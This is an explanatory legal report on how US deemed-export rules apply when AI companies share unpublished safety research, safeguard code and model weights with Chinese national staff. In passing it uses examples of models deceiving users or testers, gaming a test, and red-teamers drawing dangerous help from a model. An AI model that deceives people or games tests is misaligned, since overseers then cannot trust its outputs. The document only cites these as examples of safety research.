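# US deemed-export rules and Chinese nationals' access to unpublished AI safety research at American companies

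## The deemed-export rule and the people it concerns

The United States restricts exports of many civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses, and the restrictions apply inside the country too. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company that shows technical information to a foreign citizen in a California office may have made a "deemed export" to that person's country, much as if it had emailed the file there. Defense contractors, chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked with the rule for decades. It now matters to American AI companies too, because they employ many researchers from China and keep some of their safety research unpublished.

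Suppose a Chinese citizen works for an AI company in San Francisco on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, and a colleague gives her an unpublished report on why the company's newest model sometimes deceives its users. The deemed-export rule determines whether the company has exported something to China by sharing the report with her.

An American company that shares unpublished AI safety research with a Chinese national has quite possibly made an export, but it probably did not need a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, explicitly warns against confusing whether something is an export with whether it needs a license.

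### Agencies, lists and licenses

The deemed-export rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items. These have both civilian uses and military, terrorist, weapons-of-mass-destruction or police uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issues licenses and brings enforcement cases. The State Department regulates weapons themselves under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

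BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the items it controls for specific reasons, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, ECCN 3A090 covers certain advanced chips of the kind used in AI data centers, and 3E001 covers technology for developing and producing chips and other electronics. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. An EAR99 item can usually go to China without a license unless BIS has separately restricted the recipient or the purpose.

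A license is BIS's permission for a particular export. A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions export without applying case by case.

The list contains little about AI research. In *AI Export Controls*, a note in a Berkeley law journal, Cremean (2025) found that the government had been slow to add AI to the list even after flagging it as a high-risk emerging technology. The controls it did adopt were mostly on hardware, and the few on software were narrow. Cremean thinks broader software controls would not work, and so is not neutral on what BIS should do next, but the note's description of the existing entries does not depend on that opinion.

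### The order of questions

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may carry out a transaction subject to the EAR without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on five kinds of fact: the item's classification, its destination, who will use it, what they will use it for, and certain kinds of conduct, such as financing a weapons project. When colleagues in the same office share a document, the company can take the questions in this order.

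1. **Is the material subject to the EAR?** The starting point is very broad, since it takes in every item in the United States. BIS then excludes several kinds of information, among them published material, the results of fundamental research and the contents of published patents. Information also falls outside if it is not "technology" in the regulations' sense, which is information necessary for the development, production, use or similar handling of an item. If the material is outside the EAR, the inquiry ends here.
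2. **Has the company released it?** A release happens when a foreign person learns technology or source code by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange.
3. **To which country?** The export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person under the rule, so showing her the material is no export at all.
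4. **How is it classified?** The company looks for an ECCN that describes the material. If none does, the material is EAR99.
5. **Does a license requirement apply, and does it cover deemed exports?** BIS publishes a Country Chart that pairs each reason for control with each country. Even where the chart calls for a license for China, the company has to check the wording of the control, because BIS has written some requirements to reach shipments abroad but not releases to staff at home. Separate restrictions on particular users and uses can catch EAR99 material as well.
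6. **Does a license exception apply?** If the company meets every condition of one, it can go ahead without a license.

The last question, whether an exception applies, seldom changes the outcome for Chinese staff. Some exceptions let companies release controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security. The outcome for a Chinese colleague therefore depends almost entirely on the earlier questions, above all classification.

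If the company means to keep the San Francisco report secret, and the report contains enough detail about how the model works to count as technology, it is subject to the EAR. The colleague released it by handing it over, and that release was an export to China. But no entry on the Commerce Control List is aimed at findings about why a chatbot deceives people, so the report would ordinarily be EAR99, and the company could share it without asking BIS.

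If a safety report's appendix reproduces a model's detailed answers about making a chemical weapon, those pages could match an entry on the control list. The regulations classify the information itself, so a safety motive neither exempts it nor counts against it. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

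### What safety work looks like inside a company

"Safety work" here means research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and hard to misuse. Companies do several kinds of safety work, and not all of them raise the same export questions.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by looking at its internal workings. A researcher might find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a false answer, then suppress that pattern and see whether the answer changes. Researchers often write up the result in a short memo with charts, but getting the result usually requires the model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's code they allow someone to run or modify it. So a Chinese researcher who repeats the experiment may need very different access from one who reads the memo.

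Alignment training methods are ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend, such as by following instructions, admitting uncertainty, and refusing to help with a crime. A method consists of example conversations, rules for grading the model's answers, and the settings of the training run. This is the safety work closest to the commercial product, because the training that makes a model honest and obedient also makes it more useful to customers. A company may therefore guard these methods for business reasons unrelated to export law.

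Evaluation results record how a model performed on a set of tests, often before its release. Many are tables of scores, such as how often the model gave in to a manipulative user. A reader learns little about how to build or operate anything from a score alone, but can learn much more from the test questions and full transcripts.

That difference is sharpest in misuse tests, where staff or contractors play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model, including help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A tester who succeeds sees the dangerous material. Just Security's example of how safety work can trigger the deemed-export rule is an evaluation of this kind before a model's release, which could pass controlled information to whoever runs it, even if BIS does not control the model.

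Safeguard code is the software around a model for screening requests, blocking certain answers and alerting staff to suspicious use. The deemed-export rule can apply when a foreign person is given the source code, which programmers read and write, but not when they are given only the object code, the compiled version that a machine runs.

Access to unreleased models fits the old categories least well. A company can classify a report and decide who may open it, but a model produces new text in response to each request, so whether a researcher receives controlled technology may depend on what she types. Just Security notes that the versions staff use internally are also typically more capable and less restricted than the public ones. The article recommends that companies log the inputs and outputs of their internal models.

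A single project can involve most of this. Someone studying why a model's refusals fail may read the safeguard code, query an unreleased version, collect harmful answers and write up the cause. Asking only whether a company's "safety team" needs licenses is therefore too broad.

### How many people the rule concerns

Among Chinese researchers, the deemed-export rule concerns only those whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is Chinese and who have neither a US green card nor protected status, such as that of a refugee. Nobody outside American AI companies can say how many such people work there, because company-level figures on foreign staff are not public, as Just Security notes, and the national counts mostly measure something else.

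The best of those counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and group them by where they earned their first degree. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Paulson Institute study found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, is the newest edition of the same series. It covers more than 10,000 authors at the 2025 conference and reports that the share has risen four percentage points since 2022. Together the two figures imply a share of roughly 42 percent, but the estimate is imprecise because the earlier edition used a much smaller sample.

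That number covers universities as well as companies. A smaller study, Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), gives some idea of the split. It traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies. More than half of those 41 worked for seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Press accounts are consistent with these figures but don't add a count. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports a joke told to new hires in Meta's AI division that they need to know two languages, the company's own programming language and Mandarin.

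Where a researcher earned a first degree is a poor guide to legal status. Sheehan and Zhuang call it a rough proxy for country of origin, which can itself differ from citizenship. It includes people who have since become Americans, green card holders or citizens of a third country, and it misses Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States. The first error is probably larger for senior staff, because everyone in the 2019 group who stayed has had at least six years to seek permanent residency. The study did not record who obtained it. The sample is also drawn from conference papers, so it is less likely to include researchers whose employers keep their work secret, and secret work is what is at issue here.

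Counting by birthplace has much the same problem. The most widely used figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure dates from July 2023, covers researchers from every country, and would include an American citizen who was born in Shanghai and moved to the US as a child.

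Visa records are closer to the legal test, since H-1B holders are not permanent residents, but the published totals combine all nationalities. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reported from government data that Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The company can therefore have hired at most 219 Chinese nationals on this visa over those six years. The figure excludes people on other visas and includes anyone who has since left or received a green card. Meta had around 6,300 approvals in 2025 alone, covering every kind of job.

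*H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, identified 1,043 AI workers nationwide in the H-1B records for fiscal 2024. It found 811 by their job titles and the other 232 because they held technical jobs at small AI companies. Such counts depend heavily on definitions. This one would miss a researcher at a large firm whose visa form reads "software engineer", and the estimates it cites for the whole US AI workforce range from about 40,000 to 285,000.

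The number of people affected by the rule is falling as fewer Chinese researchers arrive, but rising as some already in the country have more difficulty becoming exempt. The Carnegie Endowment found that the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Recent arrivals are the most likely to be on temporary visas. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which Rahman describes as a key step toward a green card for some foreign workers. A Chinese engineer whose application stalls at this step remains a foreign person under the EAR during the delay.

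## When showing unpublished work to a Chinese national counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR) sets out what counts as an export and what the bureau leaves unregulated.

### Published work and work meant for publication

Under § 734.7, unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Posting them on an open website qualifies, as does presenting them at a conference that any interested person can attend. Most of the present wording dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS kept internet posting in the rule despite one commenter's objection that it was a loophole, since the site could be obscure and the posting brief.

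Under the same section, sending a manuscript to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or conference organizers counts as publishing it, provided the sender intends the contents to become public if the venue accepts them. A safety team drafting a paper for NeurIPS can therefore send the draft to a Chinese co-author without exporting anything. This applies only to what is in the draft, so if the team leaves out the training settings to keep competitors from copying them, those settings remain subject to the EAR.

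Fundamental research has its own exclusion, in § 734.8. It covers technology and software that come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish, people in the field ordinarily publish such results, and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The section used to have separate provisions for universities, federal agencies and businesses. BIS largely merged them in 2016, so an interpretability team at a private AI company can qualify on much the same terms as a professor.

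Company research usually fails to qualify as fundamental research because the company keeps it secret. Under Note 2 to § 734.8(a), results become subject to the EAR once the researcher or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes a model express uncertainty more often, and plans a paper on it. While the team is free to publish, showing the notes to a Chinese colleague is not an export. If management then decides to keep the method secret, the same notes become subject to the EAR, and showing them to her from then on would be a deemed export.

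A company can probably lose the exclusion without making any such decision. Results count as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. If staff need permission to publish and management can refuse it for competitive reasons, their unreleased work seems to fail that test, even if everyone hopes to publish it. This is an inference from the wording of Part 734, which does not discuss such approval processes.

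Some reviews before publication do preserve the exclusion:

- A check for patentable inventions, if it delays publication only temporarily.
- A sponsor's check that the paper does not give away confidential information that the sponsor supplied.
- Review by a federal agency, or a federally funded research center, of its own scientists' work.
- Voluntary review by the US government, if the researchers then release the work in line with the outcome.

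A delay in publishing research does not by itself make showing it to a Chinese national an export. In 2015 BIS proposed requiring publication without delay, but it dropped that condition from the 2016 final rule after a commenter pointed out that papers are delayed for many reasons.

None of these covers a kind of review that is particularly relevant to safety work, in which a company withholds a paper because the details would help someone misuse a model. Note 2 covers results that a company keeps "restricted or proprietary", whatever its motive. A company that withholds new ways of defeating a model's safeguards out of caution therefore brings them into the EAR. It might have kept them out by sending the paper to a government agency for vetting and following the advice. If the company later lifts its restriction, the results can qualify for exclusion from the EAR again.

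The exclusion also does not cover technology or software that a company releases so that someone can carry out fundamental research. Under Note 1 to § 734.8(a), these remain subject to the EAR. If a Chinese researcher is writing a publishable paper on how an unreleased model represents false statements, the company can let her discuss her findings with anyone, but it needs to analyze separately whether it can give her the model's code and weights.

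BIS regulates unpublished, proprietary information only if it is "technology." The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions* gives the full definition, which extends to information needed to install, maintain or repair an item. Technology can take any form, including speech. A slide reporting that a model deceived its testers in one run out of fifty probably doesn't qualify, since nobody could use that number to build or operate anything. The prompts, training settings and code behind the number are much more likely to qualify. In 2016, BIS suggested asking, as a rough check, whether the holder would readily share the information with competitors.

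### What counts as a release

No deemed export happens until something passes to the foreign person, whether by inspection or in a spoken or written exchange (§ 734.15).

Reading a design document qualifies, and so does watching a colleague's screen while he scrolls through training code. A code review, where one programmer checks another's changes before the team adopts them, also qualifies because the reviewer has to read source code. A lunchtime conversation about exactly how the company stopped its model from gaming a test is an exchange too, even though no document is involved.

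BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology needed to make it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Three commenters worried that the regulation did not make this explicit enough, but BIS thought the intent was clear and left the text unchanged, so the distinction appears only in the explanation published with the rule. Lawyers still rely on that explanation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay about one of the Anthropic models that Commerce restricted that month, quotes the passage as BIS's position.

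A Chinese employee whose account could open a sensitive file has not received it until she opens it. But if the company keeps no record of who opened which files, it will struggle to show later that she never opened the file.

Under § 734.19, someone who needs authorization to transfer technology or software also needs comparable authorization to share a password, decryption key or other "access information" for it if he knows that an unauthorized release will result. The rule therefore covers a manager who knowingly gives a Chinese engineer unauthorized access by sending her the key to a controlled folder, but not an administrator who issues routine logins to the whole staff without knowing that such a release will result.

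The person who uses the password is also responsible under § 734.15(b), and the rule does not require knowledge. In BIS's 2016 example of a hacked database, the hacker caused the release, and the company that stored the technology there did not, unless it conspired with him or knew what he would do. By the same logic, an employee who opens a folder out of curiosity could make an unauthorized release to herself without realizing that anything in it needed a license.

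Under § 734.18(c), access to encrypted data without the key is not a release if the data is unclassified and nobody intentionally stores it in one of a group of countries that includes China. The encryption must be end-to-end and either meet a US federal standard or be at least as effective. Under these conditions, a Chinese systems engineer can maintain the company's encrypted backups if she has no means of decrypting them.

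AI companies benefit less from the object code exclusion in § 734.13 than other software firms might, because much AI research code is written in Python, which programmers normally share and run as readable text.

Part 734 has no specific provision for a Chinese researcher who makes a discovery herself. Nobody has revealed it to her, so there seems to be no release under the definitions. Her employer may still have released the code she worked with, and a colleague who explains how to improve her method may release something new.

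### Which country the export goes to

Section 734.13(b) uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the general policy is that whichever status the person obtained last governs. BIS followed this test as a policy for years before writing it into the regulations in 2016, and has rejected a test based on country of birth.

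The order in which a person obtained citizenship and residency can therefore matter more than her passport. A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain counts as British for this purpose, even if her only passport is Chinese. Likewise, a Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese.

If someone's status is unclear, the company should ask BIS, which looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more strongly connected to. The guidance gives the example of a case where some information links the person to prohibited activities, such as missile or nuclear work. Status can also be unclear because countries define permanent residency differently. Commenters on the 2016 rule raised this, and BIS agreed that they had a point but found the issue too complex to settle in that rule. Part 734 still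 does not define the term.

The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that these rules count a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A release to someone who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago therefore still counts as an export to China. A company that does both commercial and military work may need to treat the same employee differently under the two sets of rules. Neither set applies to releases to a person with a US green card.

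### Five cases

Suppose an AI company has an unpublished report on a new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, with source code in an appendix. The company intends to keep the report secret, so it is subject to the EAR. Whether any of the exports below would need a license depends on how the company classifies the report.

When a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa reads the unpublished report at her desk in San Francisco, a deemed export to China occurs. Giving her account permission to open the report is not itself an export. The type of visa doesn't matter, so the same rule applies to a Chinese student intern. A more recent tie to another country could change the destination. For example, if she became a permanent resident of Singapore after leaving China, the export is to Singapore.

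The colleague at the next desk is also a Chinese citizen, but he has a green card. His reading the report is not an export, because § 734.18(a)(2) excludes transfers between people in the United States when the recipient is not a foreign person. The exclusion does not cover what he does with the report afterward. If he emails it to a friend in Shanghai, he has exported it, and if he explains the method to the H-1B holder, he has made a deemed export.

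Another employee was born in Chengdu and became a Canadian citizen in 2019. He has no green card, so he is a foreign person and showing him the report is a deemed export. But it counts as an export to Canada, and BIS requires far fewer licenses for Canada than for China. If the arms-export rules applied to the report, showing it to him would count as an export to China as well.

Suppose a researcher from a Beijing university, a Chinese citizen, tours an American AI company. Walking past a row of monitors probably reveals nothing to her. A whiteboard showing the full training method could reveal it, and arguing that she could not have understood it might not help the company. BIS replaced "gleaned" with "revealed" in the related definition of technology in 2016, after a commenter objected that the older word made the result depend on the viewer's ability. Questions and answers after the tour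 are riskier, because the hosts may explain what the whiteboard left out. They can safely discuss the company's published papers. If her own work is fundamental research, they can also give her a draft that the company intends to publish. They should also check whether her university is one of those that BIS names in its export restrictions.

The last employee, an American citizen visiting relatives in Beijing, logs in and downloads the report. This is an export even though no foreign person has seen the report, because § 734.13(a)(1) covers sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. It is an actual export, not a deemed one, so his citizenship is irrelevant and the exclusion for object code does not apply. If BIS had exempted deemed exports from a license requirement, that exemption would not cover his download either.

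Encryption might keep a transmission to an employee in China from counting as an export. Under § 734.18(a)(5), it is not an export if the data stays encrypted all the way from the company's system to the employee's and the section's other conditions are met. This applies even if the sender and recipient are the same person. But the data must not be intentionally stored in China, and saving a copy to the employee's laptop there would appear to break that condition. Encryption would help less if the employee were a Chinese citizen, because opening the file would release the technology to her in China, and § 734.15(b) would require the same authorization as an export. US employers' own traveling staff can also use a license exception for technology their employer exports temporarily, if they meet its conditions. BIS declined in 2016 to extend that exception to foreign subsidiaries.

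### Are model weights technology, source code or object code?

Model weights are harder to classify than reports or programs. Giving weights to a Chinese researcher in California can be a deemed export if they are technology or source code, but not if they are object code. Sending them to China would be an export either way.

Source code is the least plausible of the three, because weights contain no instructions that a programmer could read.

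Object code is a closer but imperfect comparison for model weights. Harvard Law Review describes it as the inscrutable version of a program that a computer executes, which also fits a file of hundreds of billions of numbers fairly well. But a compiler produces object code by translating source code, while weights come from training on data. Weights also need separate software to load them and carry out the calculations.

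The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified the weights of the most advanced closed models as technology (the "E" in ECCN 4E091) in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing that rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but the rule remains the best evidence of how BIS viewed weights. Its new license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. That exemption would have been pointless if giving weights to a foreign employee were not a deemed export.

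Outside lawyers mostly agree. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review concluded that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

The argument still has a gap, because information counts as technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using some item. Mayer Brown made this point about the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which restricted two models without identifying any item for which they were necessary. For weights, the natural answer is that they are necessary for using the model, which BIS described in 2025 as a software program. That works if the model is the software and the weights are something it needs, but it is circular if the weights largely are the model, as many engineers would say. The EAR list "models" among the forms technology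 can take, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

Even if weights are technology, it is unclear what it means to reveal them. A researcher could scroll through the numbers for a week and learn nothing she could use, but if she copies the file, she has everything she needs to run the model. The definition of a deemed export can cover copying because it includes "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. One commenter on the 2016 rule found "otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept it because releases are only one kind of transfer. Copying the weights to a Chinese researcher's machine is therefore best treated as a deemed export, even if she never looks at them.

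Much interpretability work falls short of that. The researcher may send an experiment to a company server, which loads the weights, runs the test and returns a chart. She has not received the weights, though the chart itself could contain technology. If her account also lets her copy the weights file but she has not done so, she has only potential access, which is not a release according to BIS's 2016 explanation.

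This is also why a control on weights would mainly affect employees. When customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, as Rozenshtein points out, so such a control would not reach ordinary users, but it would reach the company's own foreign researchers. Some of them might be the people the company needs to fix the security flaw that worried the government. Whether using a model over the internet is itself a release is a separate dispute, which the June 2026 order made public.

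## Why most AI safety research needs no license

Most unpublished safety research at an American AI company matches no entry on the Commerce Control List, so it is EAR99 if it counts as technology at all. Either way, the company can ordinarily show it to a Chinese national without a license. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of the most advanced models, but it never enforced that control and removed it in November 2026.

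### How a company classifies an AI method

A company normally classifies its own work. If it can't tell which entry fits, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an official classification or an advisory opinion, using the procedures in the bureau's *Part 748*.

Each entry's code roughly indicates what it covers. The first digit is a broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter is the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. So 3A090 covers electronic equipment, specifically advanced chips, and 3E001 covers technology for electronics.

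Most technology entries cover information about some other item on the list. *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, is typical. Its license requirement for advanced chips extends to 3E001, but only to the technology for chips in 3A090 and some related entries. The company therefore has to work out what its information is for. Information for developing or producing a listed chip falls under 3E001, but if the information is for developing something that isn't on the list, usually no technology entry covers it.

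General-purpose AI models are not on the list. Neither is the know-how for training them, explaining their behavior or making them refuse dangerous requests.

Safety researchers run many of their experiments on listed chips, but this does not change the classification, because reading a training script teaches someone how to train a model, not how to design or manufacture the chip.

A company that goes through a typical safety project piece by piece would probably reach these results:

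- **An alignment training method.** The grading rules, example conversations and training settings are technology for developing a model. No entry covers that model, so they are EAR99.
- **An interpretability technique.** Instructions for finding and suppressing a pattern of internal activity are EAR99 for the same reason.
- **Evaluation results.** If the test questions and code count as technology or software, their classification depends on what they test for.
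- **Safeguard code.** This is software, so the company looks at the D entries as well. Many of those also depend on a listed item, and a program that screens a chatbot's answers would ordinarily be EAR99.

The main exceptions are projects whose subject matter is on the list, which has entries for some cyberattack tools and for biological, chemical and nuclear know-how. BIS can also temporarily control an emerging technology while it decides on a permanent classification.

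Lawyers have published far more about chips and weights than about alignment methods, so the conclusion that these methods are EAR99 rests mainly on the wording of the list. BIS's January 2025 rule supports that reading. BIS had to create a new entry to control the most advanced models, and it limited that entry to weights, though it could have added the methods for training those models. Cremean's finding that the existing software controls on AI are few and narrow also supports the conclusion.

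### Information about advanced chips

Some safety work does involve chip designs. Suppose an AI company is developing its own chip, and its safety team wants the chip to keep a tamper-proof record of training runs. A Chinese engineer on the team would need to read the design documents. If the chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090, those documents fall under 3E001, and sending them to China would require a license because BIS controls them for "regional stability".

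Showing her the documents in California does not require a license on regional-stability grounds. Section 742.6(a)(6)(iv) excludes deemed exports from the regional-stability requirements for advanced chips, computers that contain them, the fast memory used with them and certain chipmaking equipment, along with the related software and technology. The exclusion applies to employees, interns and visitors of any nationality. It does not cover sending the documents abroad.

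This exclusion is a considerable gap in rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to keep the same technology out of China. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to restrict China's access to technologies that China could use to modernize its military. BIS invited comments that year on applying the chip controls to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exclusion was still in the regulations in June 2026.

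BIS rewrote part of the same paragraph in November 2026, when it dropped a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and went back to requiring licenses for particular countries, which still include China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) summarizes these changes without mentioning the deemed-export exclusion. The exclusion therefore probably survives, but a company should check the current text before relying on it.

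The exclusion removes only certain regional-stability requirements, so the company also has to check the other reasons for control. An ECCN often lists several, and General Prohibition One, the basic ban on exporting listed items without a license, applies if any of them requires a license for the destination. 3E001 is a broad entry, and BIS controls much of it for national security under § 742.4. If the engineer's documents also describe a component that BIS controls for national security, the company may need a license for that part. BIS sometimes writes matching requirements into both sections, as it did for quantum technology in 2024, so someone who reads only § 742.6 can miss the national-security requirement.

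### The control on model weights

The January 2025 entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not public) trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

Open models were exempt, however much computing power had gone into them. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, even above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. So each time somebody released a stronger open model, some closed models would have become exempt.

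Section 742.6(a)(13) required a license to export covered weights to any country. Without an exemption for staff, an American company would have needed licenses for its Canadian and British researchers as well as its Chinese ones. BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent and regular employees of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or a listed ally. The exemption had no nationality condition, so it applied to a Chinese citizen who was a permanent and regular employee of an American AI company on the same terms as a Canadian.

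Several groups fell outside the exemption:

- Visiting researchers, such as a professor on sabbatical who was still employed by a university.
- Interns, since most stay for only a few months.
- Short-term contractors, such as a specialist hired for a few weeks to attack a model before its release.
- Staff in the American office of a company headquartered in China or another unlisted country.

It was less clear whether new hires qualified, because a permanent employee is someone employed for at least a year. That could mean that the person has already worked there for a year or that the job is meant to last that long. In its September 2024 controls, BIS set this definition aside for one purpose, explaining that the employees in question "may be newly hired", which suggests BIS thought new hires might not otherwise qualify.

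The rule's license exception would not have covered a Chinese intern. It allowed companies from the United States and certain allies to export closed weights, but not to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

#### What happened to the control

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce any part of it, including the control on model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

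Commerce's announcement left unclear whether the rule still existed. Commerce "announced" the rescission in one version of the press release and "initiated" it in the other. The difference mattered because an agency normally has to publish a new rule to repeal an old one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into it. Commerce told the GAO in January 2026 that the rule's text would stay in the regulations until BIS finished the formal rescission process.

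In May 2026, GAO found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The license requirement for model weights was still in § 742.6 on June 8.

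BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and noted that it had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. The removal is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the interim final rule. As of December 2026, the list therefore has no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models.

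For the eighteen months between the compliance date and the repeal, a company that gave covered weights to a Chinese intern without a license was violating a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce. A cautious lawyer might still have advised against sharing the weights, since the government could withdraw that promise more easily than it could withdraw a regulation.

### Controls that do single out Chinese nationals

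BIS took a different approach in September 2024, when it restricted quantum technology and a new kind of transistor called gate-all-around. The transistor's gate surrounds the channel that carries the current on every side, which gives better control over very small circuits. ECCN 3E905 covers the technology for developing or producing chips that use these transistors.

These controls apply to exports to any country, but BIS relaxed them for foreign employees. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* says BIS did this to avoid disrupting research already under way. Under § 742.6(a)(10), a company can generally show the restricted quantum and transistor technology to a French or Indian employee without a license. The exclusion does not cover anyone whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country in Group D:1 or D:5. Group D:1 lists countries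 that BIS treats as national security concerns, D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, and China is on both.

BIS then partly eased its restrictions. General Order No. 6, in a supplement to Part 736, gives companies a general license for some of these releases. Companies can use this license without applying for it, but they have to keep records and report to BIS every year.

For transistor technology, the general license lets nationals of D:1 and D:5 countries whom a company already employed on September 6, 2024 keep receiving the technology, including later versions. A Chinese engineer hired the following week needs an individual license. Companies also cannot use the general license for certain work directed by a business headquartered in one of those countries.

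For quantum technology, the general license has no hiring-date cutoff, so a company can use it for a Chinese physicist it hires today. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the controls, it asked for comments on whether to adopt a different licensing policy for quantum deemed exports.

The table compares how § 742.6 and General Order No. 6 treat three employees as of mid-2026. It assumes that none of them is on a restricted-party list and that no other reason for control applies.

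| Technology | Chinese national employed on September 6, 2024 | Chinese national hired later | French national hired later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | No license | No license | No license |
| Gate-all-around transistors | General license, with annual report | Individual license | No license |
| Quantum items | No license | General license, with annual report | No license |
| Closed model weights (4E091, since repealed) | No license if a permanent and regular employee | No license if a permanent and regular employee | No license if a permanent and regular employee |

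The November 2026 rule did not amend Part 736, so it left General Order No. 6 in place.

Few safety researchers will need to know how to manufacture a gate-all-around transistor, but the 2024 controls show that BIS can write a restriction aimed at Chinese staff and even make it depend on when they were hired. Four months later, BIS chose to distinguish between people by their job instead when it wrote the control on model weights.

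### When EAR99 work still needs a license

EAR99 material is not subject to requirements that depend on the Commerce Control List, but several of the ten general prohibitions in Part 736 apply regardless of classification. License exceptions are also much less useful against those prohibitions because, apart from a few specified cases, they apply only to the first three of the ten.

Under General Prohibition Five, a company needs a license to knowingly export anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 material, to a user or for a purpose that Part 744 restricts. The restricted users include organizations on BIS's Entity List, and the restricted purposes include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. General Prohibition Four bars dealings that would violate an order denying someone export privileges.

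Part 744 restricts particular users and uses, and most Chinese employees of an American AI company fall under neither restriction. A person's Chinese citizenship is not evidence that she plans to build a weapon or work for a listed organization. The analysis changes if the company learns something specific that suggests she does.

Suppose a Chinese researcher tells her manager that she intends to send the company's unpublished safeguard code to her former supervisor, whose laboratory in China is on the Entity List. The code is EAR99, so until then the company could show it to her without a license, but sending it to the laboratory would require one. If the manager then gives her the latest version, the company risks violating General Prohibition Ten, which forbids transferring an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If the manager finds out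 after she has sent the code, the company needs advice before doing anything further with it.

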